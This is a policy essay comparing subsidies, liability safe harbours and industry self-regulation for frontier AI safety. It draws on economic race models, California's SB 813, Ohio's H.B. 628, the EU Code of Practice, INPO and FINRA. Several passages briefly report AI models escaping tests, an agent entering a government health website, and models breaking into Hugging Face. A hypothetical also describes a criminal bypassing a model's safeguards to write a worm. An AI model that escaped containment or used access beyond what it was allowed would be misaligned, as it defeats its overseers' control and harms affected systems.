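Arbel says that these incentives have "positive expected value, with little downside". Economic models are less reassuring, at least for subsidies that developers can spend as they like. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competitors racing to build a powerful AI system. Each competitor decides how much computing power to buy and how to split it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the competitors' total performance. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, which destroys the prize and harms everyone.

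Leaving out constants for how productive each competitor is, the model has two production rules:

- performance = (compute spent on performance)^β
- safety = (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder systems are to make safe as they become more powerful. "Safety" is the odds that the competitor avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

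Cheaper computing power lets every competitor buy more compute for both safety and performance. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a competitor doubles the compute it spends on each. Its performance rises by 41%. If θ is 0.5, the extra safety work more than offsets the added risk, and the odds of avoiding a disaster improve from 4 to 1 to about 4.8 to 1. If θ is 2, the stronger system is so much harder to control that the odds fall to about 2.8 to 1, which lowers the chance of avoiding a disaster from 80% to 74%. In general, when competitors are identical, cheaper compute makes the outcome less safe if θ is greater than α ÷ β, but nobody has measured θ for frontier AI.

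A government could instead subsidise one competitor. With a large enough subsidy, the others can no longer compete, and the favoured company is free to put its effort into safety. In the model, this can make the chance of disaster as small as the government likes. It also creates a near-monopoly, and the result does not strictly hold if the company values better performance for its own sake. A modest subsidy can make disaster more likely, because the other companies may neglect safety to keep up.

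Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more cautious company reliably helps only under quite narrow conditions. They define a cautious company as one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidising it is better than subsidising its rival if the rival thinks safety is almost free and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the two companies' beliefs are closer, or if any competitor can cause a disaster, subsidising the rival may be better.

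The result is even less intuitive when "cautious" means expecting a disaster to be more harmful, because subsidising the reckless company was then safer under many of the assumptions tested. Helping the cautious company puts its reckless rival behind, and the rival responds by skimping on safety. Helping the reckless company relieves that pressure, while the cautious one cuts few corners even when it is losing. A one-off game leaves out the obvious defect of such a policy, which is that companies would learn that being reckless earns them subsidies.

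Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of values, and they describe these findings as robust observations, not proofs. The model assumes that competitors know each other's characteristics and choose only once. It is better evidence that a plausible subsidy can backfire than that any particular subsidy would.

### Paying for safety work or for a safe result

The compute subsidy in that model is a poor stand-in for Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's credit, which covers only safety research. Jensen's *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same model, concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising and that payments tied to what companies do are probably much better. Follow-up work with the same co-authors, which Jensen summarises in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares three versions:

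- a subsidy that companies can spend only on safety research
- a subsidy on all their spending, but only if an auditor certifies that their plans meet a safety threshold
- a penalty for companies that fail to meet the threshold

Safety-only subsidies, certified subsidies and penalties all improve safety more than a general compute subsidy does. Certified subsidies and penalties can achieve significantly more safety than safety-only subsidies, at significantly lower cost.

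One likely reason a payment for reaching a safety threshold can cost less than a percentage subsidy is that the subsidy rate has to be high enough to make the least profitable piece of safety work worthwhile, and the same rate then applies to all the rest. The threshold payment has to cover only the company's total loss from reaching the threshold. The threshold also prevents a subsidised company from becoming less safe, because the auditor judges how safe the company would be with the money. A government that picked the safest company and subsidised it would not have this protection.

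Companies might even welcome the penalty, because it would also stop their rivals from skimping on safety. But these results assume that an auditor can measure how safe a company's systems will be. A research credit needs only an estimate of what the company spent, which is much easier to get.

Other models suggest that rewards for safety work can also speed up development. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that rewarding developers who follow safety measures can, in several scenarios, increase the speed of development while keeping their choices safe. In Gan's model of three racing labs, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their original speed. But the labs move more of their computing power into capability research,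 so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario, not a forecast, so the share of the gain that is lost matters more than the level of risk. This result suggests that paying for safety is still worthwhile in a race, but reduces risk less than it would if development didn't speed up.

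### Who should get the money for everyday errors

Frontier developers are not the only companies that spend on safety. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. The provider can do safety training that benefits all of them, and each firm can add its own. The firms' costs from errors fall as the combined amount of safety work rises, but with diminishing returns. With some letters changed to avoid confusion with the compute-pricing model, each firm works towards a target level of safety:

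T = (g × b × S ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + g))

The target T rises with b, the cost of errors that more training could prevent, and with S, which measures how much a firm's profit falls when its costs rise. T falls with λ, the price of a unit of safety work. The exponent g describes how quickly errors decline with more training. If the provider's work is already worth P to the firm, the firm supplies only the remainder, T − P, or nothing if P is larger than T.

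Competing firms set higher targets than they would to maximise their joint profits, because a firm with fewer errors takes customers from its rivals. Some of the spending to meet those targets only moves customers between firms. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and g equal to 1, the formulas imply a target about 53% above the level that would maximise joint profits. However, as the number of firms grows, each earns less profit and the target itself falls, so adding competitors doesn't always make products safer.

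The provider has the opposite problem, since its fees recover only part of the value of its safety work. A provider that charges subscriptions and captures half of the gains from each deal does only about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the whole industry. This holds if the work has moderate diminishing returns for customers (an exponent of 0.5), at least while they are still adding safety training of their own.

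Subsidising the provider increases total safety only if the provider is already doing so much that the firms building the products do nothing. Otherwise the government has to subsidise those firms, because the formula for T contains no term for the provider's costs. If the target is 100 and the provider's contribution is worth 30, the firms supply 70. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 50, the firms cut theirs to 50 and the total stays at 100. The subsidy may still save the industry money, because one company does work that many would otherwise repeat.

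Tsoy also compares subsidies with audits and fines. Audits that enforce a high enough minimum level of safety and larger fines for accidents both increase safety without a subsidy budget, but they reduce profits and could slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but they need funding, and Tsoy suggests recovering part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. The comparison assumes perfect enforcement, which favours audits.

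The model excludes catastrophic risk, which limits what it implies for frontier developers. A travel agency has a reason to stop its chatbot from giving false legal advice, but little reason or ability to study whether the underlying AI model might help someone build a weapon. If nobody downstream is doing that work, a subsidy to the provider cannot displace it. The case for paying frontier developers is therefore stronger for severe risks than for the everyday errors their customers already pay to prevent.

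### Relabelled research

Arbel thinks the most serious objection is that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. A developer could collect the credit by relabeling its ordinary work as safety research. Some research also belongs in both categories, like the work on human feedback that Delaney and colleagues found to be common at the leading labs. Broad definitions make the problem worse. For example, "human-AI collaboration" could describe much of what a company does to improve its products.

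Eyal-Cohen and Arbel respond by proposing that companies formally attest to their claims and that outsiders audit them. An earlier version of the proposal, Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), would require detailed records of safety work and draw on emerging industry benchmarks and the IRS's experience of judging research claims. Arbel concedes there that accepted measures of safety are lacking and that tax officials may not have the expertise to judge AI claims. Arbel therefore proposes starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refining them over time, arguing that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research.

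In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel argues that AI labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so devising elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, especially given the risk of a scandal.

This reply is not convincing, because relabelling doesn't require any diversion. The company continues its existing research and reports it as safety work. In the earlier example, a developer that relabelled $40 million of existing capability research as safety research would collect another $10 million, twice what it received for its $20 million of new safety work. If the credit covered only spending above the previous year's, the developer could gain only once from each piece of research, since the relabelled work would count towards the next baseline. If it covered all qualifying spending, the developer could collect the $10 million every year.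 Fear of scandal would deter relabelling only if companies thought they might be found out, and US tax returns are confidential.

Attestation and audits work better, but mainly against fraud. An auditor can establish that a company employed the engineers, rented the chips and ran the experiments, and a signed statement discourages executives from inventing any of this. Neither helps officials decide how to treat a project that makes a model both more obedient and more useful, because a company can truthfully call it safety research. The IRS's experience is also less relevant than it sounds, because the existing credit requires officials to decide whether something was research and what it cost, whereas the new one would require them to decide what the research was for.

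Requiring publication, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, would probably help more. Other researchers could then see what the public had paid for and object if it looked like ordinary product development. Officials could also require companies to classify both years' spending the same way, so they could not use a narrow definition for the baseline and a broad one for the claim.

The more reliable solution is to pay for a short list of activities that have little commercial value, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, giving outside evaluators access and protecting models from theft. These are easier to recognise, and developers are less likely to be doing enough of them already, so more of the money would fund new work. But a short list excludes much alignment research, which may matter most and is also the easiest to confuse with making a better product. Grants for specific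 projects would suit that research better than an automatic credit, since experts could judge each proposal before the government paid for it.

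## The case for trading legal protection for verified safety

A government that doesn't want to pay developers can offer them legal protection instead. A developer opts into a safety standard and lets outsiders check its work. In return, it faces less liability when something goes wrong, or gets a simpler way to show that it obeys the law.

In the model of joining and shirking, the reward R is the expected cost of the lawsuits or investigations the developer avoids. If a developer thinks it has a 2% chance each year of losing a $5 billion case, removing that risk is worth about $100 million a year. The government spends very little, and a developer that loses its certificate also loses the protection. But the reward is only as large as the legal threat, which is uncertain for AI. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), some courts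 may hold developers responsible when criminals misuse their models, while others may refuse to hear such cases.

### Dean Ball's private certifiers

The policy analyst Dean Ball set out the main proposal for frontier AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball thinks that tort law, under which people sue over injuries and damage, is a bad way to police what customers do with a model. Victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball sees AI as a similarly basic technology with an even wider range of uses. He also objects that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases happened to reach them. His alternative works as follows:

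1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each private body publishes its own safety and security standards, and a developer that wants a certificate chooses a body.
3. The body certifies the developer if it meets the standards, and audits it once a year.
4. While it holds the certificate, the developer is not liable in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
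5. The developer loses this protection if the body finds that it has stopped complying. The protection also doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. The commission regularly audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of a negligent one. Every developer that the body certified then loses its protection.

Ball would regulate companies, not individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and because a company's internal practices matter too. He wants several private bodies to compete on cost and method, partly because he expects AI to produce better ways of auditing.

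Protected developers would still have to obey consumer protection and civil rights law. They would also remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as Ball's example of a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. OpenAI's models did something similar in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, and this safe harbour would not have covered the break-in.

Ball also suggests weaker versions. The full protection could end at a set amount of property damage, such as $500 million. Above that, the developer would get no protection, or only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. This presumption could also replace the full protection for all claims, though Ball expects that some companies would then not join.

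### California's SB 813 and its successors

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored a California bill based on the same exchange. The March 2025 version of SB 813 gave developers an affirmative defence, meaning that they could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by proving that their model was certified at the time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, called this near total immunity because the only exception was for intentional misconduct. The protection was broader than in Ball's proposal because it was not limited to misuse and also covered businesses that deployed the model.

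Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet. The two business groups objected that the criteria were vague and that industry had too small a role in the certifying bodies. Legal protection was evidently not enough to win over groups representing its likely beneficiaries.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume that the developer had taken due care until the other side produced evidence that it had not. The bill then stalled in committee. Fathom's co-founder said the next version would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). By July 2026 the bill no longer offered developers any protection from liability, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis,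 *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets California designate "independent verification organizations" but does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider such evidence, so the clause probably adds little to the reward for being audited. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the responsible state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how verifiers will qualify. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

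California therefore kept the verification and dropped most of the legal reward. Other states have been cautious too. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026 (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license verifiers.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, keeps the original exchange of legal protection for verified safety. If a licensed verifier has checked a model for a particular risk, courts would presume that the defendant is not liable for injuries arising from that risk. To overcome the presumption, the injured person would have to prove that the defendant engaged in conduct listed in the bill and that this conduct caused the injury. Both would require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". The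 list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the verifier, and failing to disclose a known weakness that the verifier's rules required the defendant to report, but not ordinary carelessness.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification mandatory for very large developers. They would have to retain a licensed verifier, which would report on them at least every six months. A June draft included a liability shield for verifiers rather than developers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Congress had not passed the bill by late November, and its sponsors were rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

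### The precedent in cybersecurity

The closest precedent is a group of state laws on data security, beginning with Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018. The act gives a business an affirmative defence when hackers steal people's personal data and those people sue the business for poor security. To use it, the business must show that it had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data. The act does not require certification in advance, so the business may have to prove in court, after the breach, that its programme was good enough.

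A growing number of states have passed such laws, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure*. Some offer less protection than Ohio's, for example only against punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate the victim.

The spread of these laws shows that legislators like the exchange, but it is not evidence that companies became more secure. Crowell & Moring recommend the laws as a way to reduce legal exposure, which is a different benefit. Measuring the effect on security would mean comparing similar companies in states with and without such a law, and separating new security programmes from those that already existed. Ohio's law also accepts compliance with federal security rules for health and financial data, so many hospitals and banks could gain the defence through work they already had to do.

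An AI version would also be harder to apply than the Ohio precedent. Ohio could refer to security frameworks that businesses had used for years, while frontier AI has no frameworks that are as settled.

### One lawsuit under different rules

The names of these protections are a limited guide to who would win a case. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to write a computer worm, which shuts down a clinic and costs it $10 million. The criminal got around the model's safeguards with a simple trick. The developer's main rivals test for this trick, but neither the developer nor the certifier did. The clinic sues the developer for negligence, and the court accepts that the misuse was foreseeable.

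| Legal rule | What the developer relies on | What happens to the clinic's claim |
|---|---|---|
| No special protection (close to SB 813 as signed) | The certificate, as one piece of evidence among others | A jury decides whether the developer was careless, and the clinic could win |
| Immunity for misuse (Ball) | A valid certificate | It fails unless the clinic shows gross negligence, recklessness or deceit |
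| Presumption of due care (SB 813, April 2025) | A valid certificate | An expert describes the rivals' tests, which probably overcomes the presumption, and the clinic could win |
| Presumption against liability (Ohio's H.B. 628) | Verification that covered this risk | It fails, because carelessness alone does not overcome the presumption |
| Affirmative defence based on a certificate (SB 813, March 2025) | Proof that the model was certified when the worm struck | It fails |
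| Affirmative defence based on conduct (Ohio's 2018 law, if it applied to AI) | Proof that the developer followed a recognised standard | It depends largely on whether the standard called for the missing test |

The April 2025 presumption would have changed very little, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless. Ohio's bill also uses the word "presumption", but its presumption works like immunity.

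Suppose the developer had known about the trick for two months and hidden it from the certifier. The developer would probably lose Ball's protection because it had deceived the certifier. Under Ohio's bill, the clinic could win if the verifier's rules required disclosure and the clinic could prove that the silence led to the attack. The March 2025 version of SB 813 might still have protected the developer. In an example from the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. A pedestrian dies, and the family cannot hold the company or the developer liable.

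### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union already offers a version of this exchange, but the reward is easier compliance with a binding law, not protection from private lawsuits. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The Act describes these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, turns them into specific measures.

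The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is only for providers of the most capable models, and a provider that signs it commits to:

- write a safety framework that defines when a risk is unacceptable, and give it to the Commission's AI Office
- assess its models for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation
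- send the AI Office a report on each model that justifies the decision to release it
- use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator
- report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of harm.

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission then focuses on checking whether the company follows the code, and can take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. A provider that does not sign, such as Meta, has the same legal duties but must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The Commission expects such a provider to explain its approach, for example by comparing its measures with the code, and has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

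The code is weaker than a safe harbour. Under its own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Nor does adherence create the legal presumption of compliance that following a formal European standard would. A signatory can still be fined, so it benefits only to the extent that the Commission treats it better than non-signatories.

That difference became more valuable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It had promised to treat signatories still implementing the code as acting in good faith, but only for the first year. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement is too short to judge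 how much easier it will be for signatories.

### What the public gives up

The main objection to legal protection is that the threat of lawsuits already makes companies careful. It gives a developer reason to look for any danger that could hurt someone, but once certified, the developer has reason to look only for the dangers the certifier checks. The Senate Judiciary Committee expected SB 813 to produce a "check-the-box" approach. It added that businesses using a certified model would have a reason not to look for dangers, so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm intentionally.

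Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor safety policy. Most cases settle or end in dismissal, awards for similar injuries vary widely, and only about half the money reaches victims. Van der Merwe and colleagues also see weaknesses in lawsuits, since cases can take years and victims may never learn that a model was involved. But they conclude that tort law should supplement regulation, and advise legislatures to be careful about letting compliance with rules block claims.

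Ball's argument is most convincing for disasters too large for any company to pay for. Lawsuits do little to prevent those, so the public gives up little deterrence and gains an audit. The argument is less convincing for harms like the clinic's, where the victim can identify the developer and the developer can afford to pay. Ball's optional $500 million limit would remove developers' legal protection for the largest harms but keep it for harms like the clinic's. That would help disaster victims, but it would rule out lawsuits in the cases where they probably deter best. The clinic could sue only the criminal, and Ball's plan includes no compensation fund.

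California's final law and the EU code avoid this problem by not limiting private lawsuits, but they also offer developers less. Stronger legal protection attracts more developers but removes more of the deterrent effect of lawsuits, so it is worth offering only if the certifier's checks are demanding.

#### Lenient certifiers

Developers would choose their own certifiers, so certifiers would have a reason to be lenient to attract customers. Ball's proposal discourages developers from choosing a lenient certifier by putting their legal protection at risk. If Companies A and B use the same certifier and Company B's model causes a major harm, both companies lose their protection if the commission finds that the certifier was negligent.

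Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. A commission might also hesitate to use it if one certifier covered most of the leading developers, because revoking that certifier's licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Fathom told the Senate committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers. With so few, developers would have less opportunity to shop for a lenient one, but the commission would also find it harder to revoke any one certifier's licence.

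Other safeguards are less drastic. SB 813 as signed bars verifiers from accepting fees that depend on an assessment's result. Ohio's bill would require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved caused a material harm of the type it was meant to prevent. The attorney general could first give the verifier a chance to fix the problem. Both safeguards depend on a state office with enough expertise to judge the verifiers, and critics of the original SB 813 doubted that California's attorney general had that expertise.

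#### Standards that age badly

A certificate can also protect a practice that later proves inadequate. In the clinic's case, nobody had told the certifier to test for the trick, so several of the rules would protect the developer. The risk is greater while the field is young. The Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the system for auditing AI "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

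Fathom argues that competing verifiers solve this problem, because the law sets the goal and the verifiers can keep improving their tests. Ohio's bill would let a verifier change its requirements as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to object. This makes standards easy to update but gives no one a reason to update them. A certified developer gains nothing from a stricter test if the old one already gives it legal protection, and a verifier that tightens its tests before its competitors do may lose customers.

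Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law deals with this more directly. When the organisation behind a security framework revises it, a business has one year to conform to the new version or lose the defence. A legislature could set a similar deadline for AI certificates, so that protection expired unless the developer met the current standard. But a year is a long time in frontier AI, and someone independent of the developers would have to write the revisions.

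## The case for industry bodies and insurers that police developers

Frontier developers understand their technology better than any government agency that might supervise them, and they have a reason to watch one another. If one company's model does serious harm, governments and customers may turn against the whole industry, including its careful companies. On 10 November 2026, the Australian government released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. It announced the same day that it would legislate safety rules for every frontier developer operating in Australia, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

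Supporters of industry bodies want to use this shared exposure to get developers to police one another. Developers would agree on standards, let experts from other companies inspect their work, and put pressure on any company that fell short. Insurers could also do some of this policing, since they lose money when a customer has an accident.

### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

The main precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, many American utility managers before 1979 treated nuclear plants like those that burned coal or gas, watching their output and leaving the difficult daily work to others. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)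 reports that President Jimmy Carter's panel on the accident recommended an industry safety body. The utilities founded INPO the same year.

INPO describes the arrangement in the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, published by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utilities oversee INPO, but they also gave it "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members" because they recognised that each utility's actions affected all the others.

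About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other utilities. The team watches the operators at work, compares what it sees with standards the industry helped write, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, so plant staff can talk openly about problems. It shares them with the utilities' chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant faces the people whose businesses that plant endangers.

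The utilities also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which can charge more to cover a badly rated plant. US law makes every reactor operator contribute if claims for harm to the public from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's private insurance. Reddy notes in an essay on insurance and AI that this gave operators another reason to watch one another.

These pressures combined at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where peer pressure worked only after the regulator had closed the plant. INPO criticised the plant's management repeatedly in the 1980s, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

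The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the utilities' dependence on one another. Rees considers INPO a surprising success and calls its method "communitarian regulation". Nuclear safety did improve, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC was also supervising the plants. NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the utilities, INPO and a strong independent regulator together in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020).

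Some critics thought the regulator had become too weak. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the government watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, a White House commission considered copying INPO for offshore drilling, but its co-chairman said any new body would supplement strong federal regulation.

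### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Inspectors see only what happens while they are there, but aviation also has a way to learn about mistakes that only the people who made them noticed. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

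The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a voluntary reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller describes a mistake or near miss to NASA. NASA removes the details that would identify the person and warns others who might face the same danger. If the mistake broke a rule, the FAA generally won't fine the person or suspend their licence, as long as it was unintentional and they reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA's role matters because pilots had been reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could ground them.

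The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) credits aviation's safety record partly to shared data and partly to an understanding that airlines do not compete on safety.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can use frontier developers' expertise and resources to address new risks without overburdening companies. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry groups, but the other two are for national regulators.

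OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that models had got out of tests, and an early warning from one might have helped the others. Under a reporting system, an engineer who saw an agent probing the limits of its test environment could tell a neutral body, which would alert every lab. At present, a developer that admits to a near miss may be handing evidence to the states that are suing OpenAI. The Australian review recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, and the government accepted this. But Piper Alderman note that the government's announcement of the new rules did not address limits on how officials could use what companies disclose.

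### What the AI industry lacks

Nuclear utilities had several advantages that AI developers lack. One was that in 1979 most of them sold electricity to customers who could not switch suppliers, so they could not win business from another utility's accident. AI developers compete for the same customers, so one company can benefit from another's embarrassment. Competition may be a problem even for nuclear power. In a comparison of nuclear and financial regulation, Wolak and Taylor credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk, but warn that changes in the structure of the electricity industry have created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances.

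The utilities also had a regulator that could close a plant. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI in the United States is CAISI, which tests models only with their developers' consent. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

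AI has an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. It helps members coordinate how they manage severe risks. By April 2026 every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to it, according to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. But the forum has no legal authority, it cannot make companies join, and no government agency supervises it. It can spread good practices among companies that want to adopt them, but it cannot stop a member from releasing a dangerous model.

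### From Hassabis's essay to a planned standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger scheme, a US-led body that would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. The government would oversee the body, industry would provide most of its funding, and independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would staff it (Scripps News, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but still chairs DeepMind, and he has said he will spend more time on policy.

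Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly considering a similar agency that month. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new oversight, and a draft White House order stalled. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

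On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. As 李 describes the plan, the authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
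- specify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
- accredit auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to do all the testing frontier models need. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies had also not set out any enforcement powers.

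The companies had announced no launch by early December. Instead, they spent the autumn on promises that each company carries out separately. Under the White House accord, each signatory hires its own auditor. On 4 December, executives from several developers attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, voluntary guidelines that King Charles III promoted and Hassabis backed. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles were not designed to shape future regulation.

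Elon Musk has proposed the closest thing to INPO's peer inspections. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September he called for the leading American labs and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour on their own. Somebody also has to require the company to fix the problems they find.

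### Self-regulation under a government agency

Thomas, a Harvard law student, would give the industry body that power by law. His example is FINRA, a supervised self-regulatory organisation, in which companies write binding rules for themselves and a government agency can reject or change them. Every American brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, which examines its members and can fine, suspend or permanently ban them from the business. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, so it does not depend on Congress for money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and requires most of its directors to come from outside the industry. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

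This structure also lets rules change quickly. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes usually take a few months, including time for public comment. An AI industry body could update a test for biological risks almost immediately when a new model made the old one too easy.

Thomas wants Congress to create a supervising agency and require the largest developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would become the self-regulatory body. If a model scored above a set threshold on a biological-risk test, its developer would have to run further tests before release. If the developer released the model anyway, the forum could suspend it and impose a fine.

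| Body | Membership | Who checks a company | What a failing company faces | Government agency behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Voluntary | INPO staff and experts from other utilities | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums | The NRC, which can close a plant |
| FINRA | Compulsory for brokerage firms | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension or a permanent ban | The SEC |
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary | Nobody | No formal penalty | None |
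| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Accredited auditors, and perhaps the authority itself | Undecided | None |
| Thomas's proposal | Compulsory for the largest developers | The forum or outside auditors | Fines, suspension of a model or a ban | A new agency |

Large developers would have to join under Thomas's plan, so it is not a voluntary scheme. It uses the industry's expertise without relying on its goodwill. Congress took a similar approach when it made the electricity industry's voluntary reliability standards mandatory. The companies' own plan resembles FINRA mainly in its tasks. Without compulsory membership or a supervising agency, it would be closer to a more ambitious Frontier Model Forum.

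### Could cooperation on safety break antitrust law?

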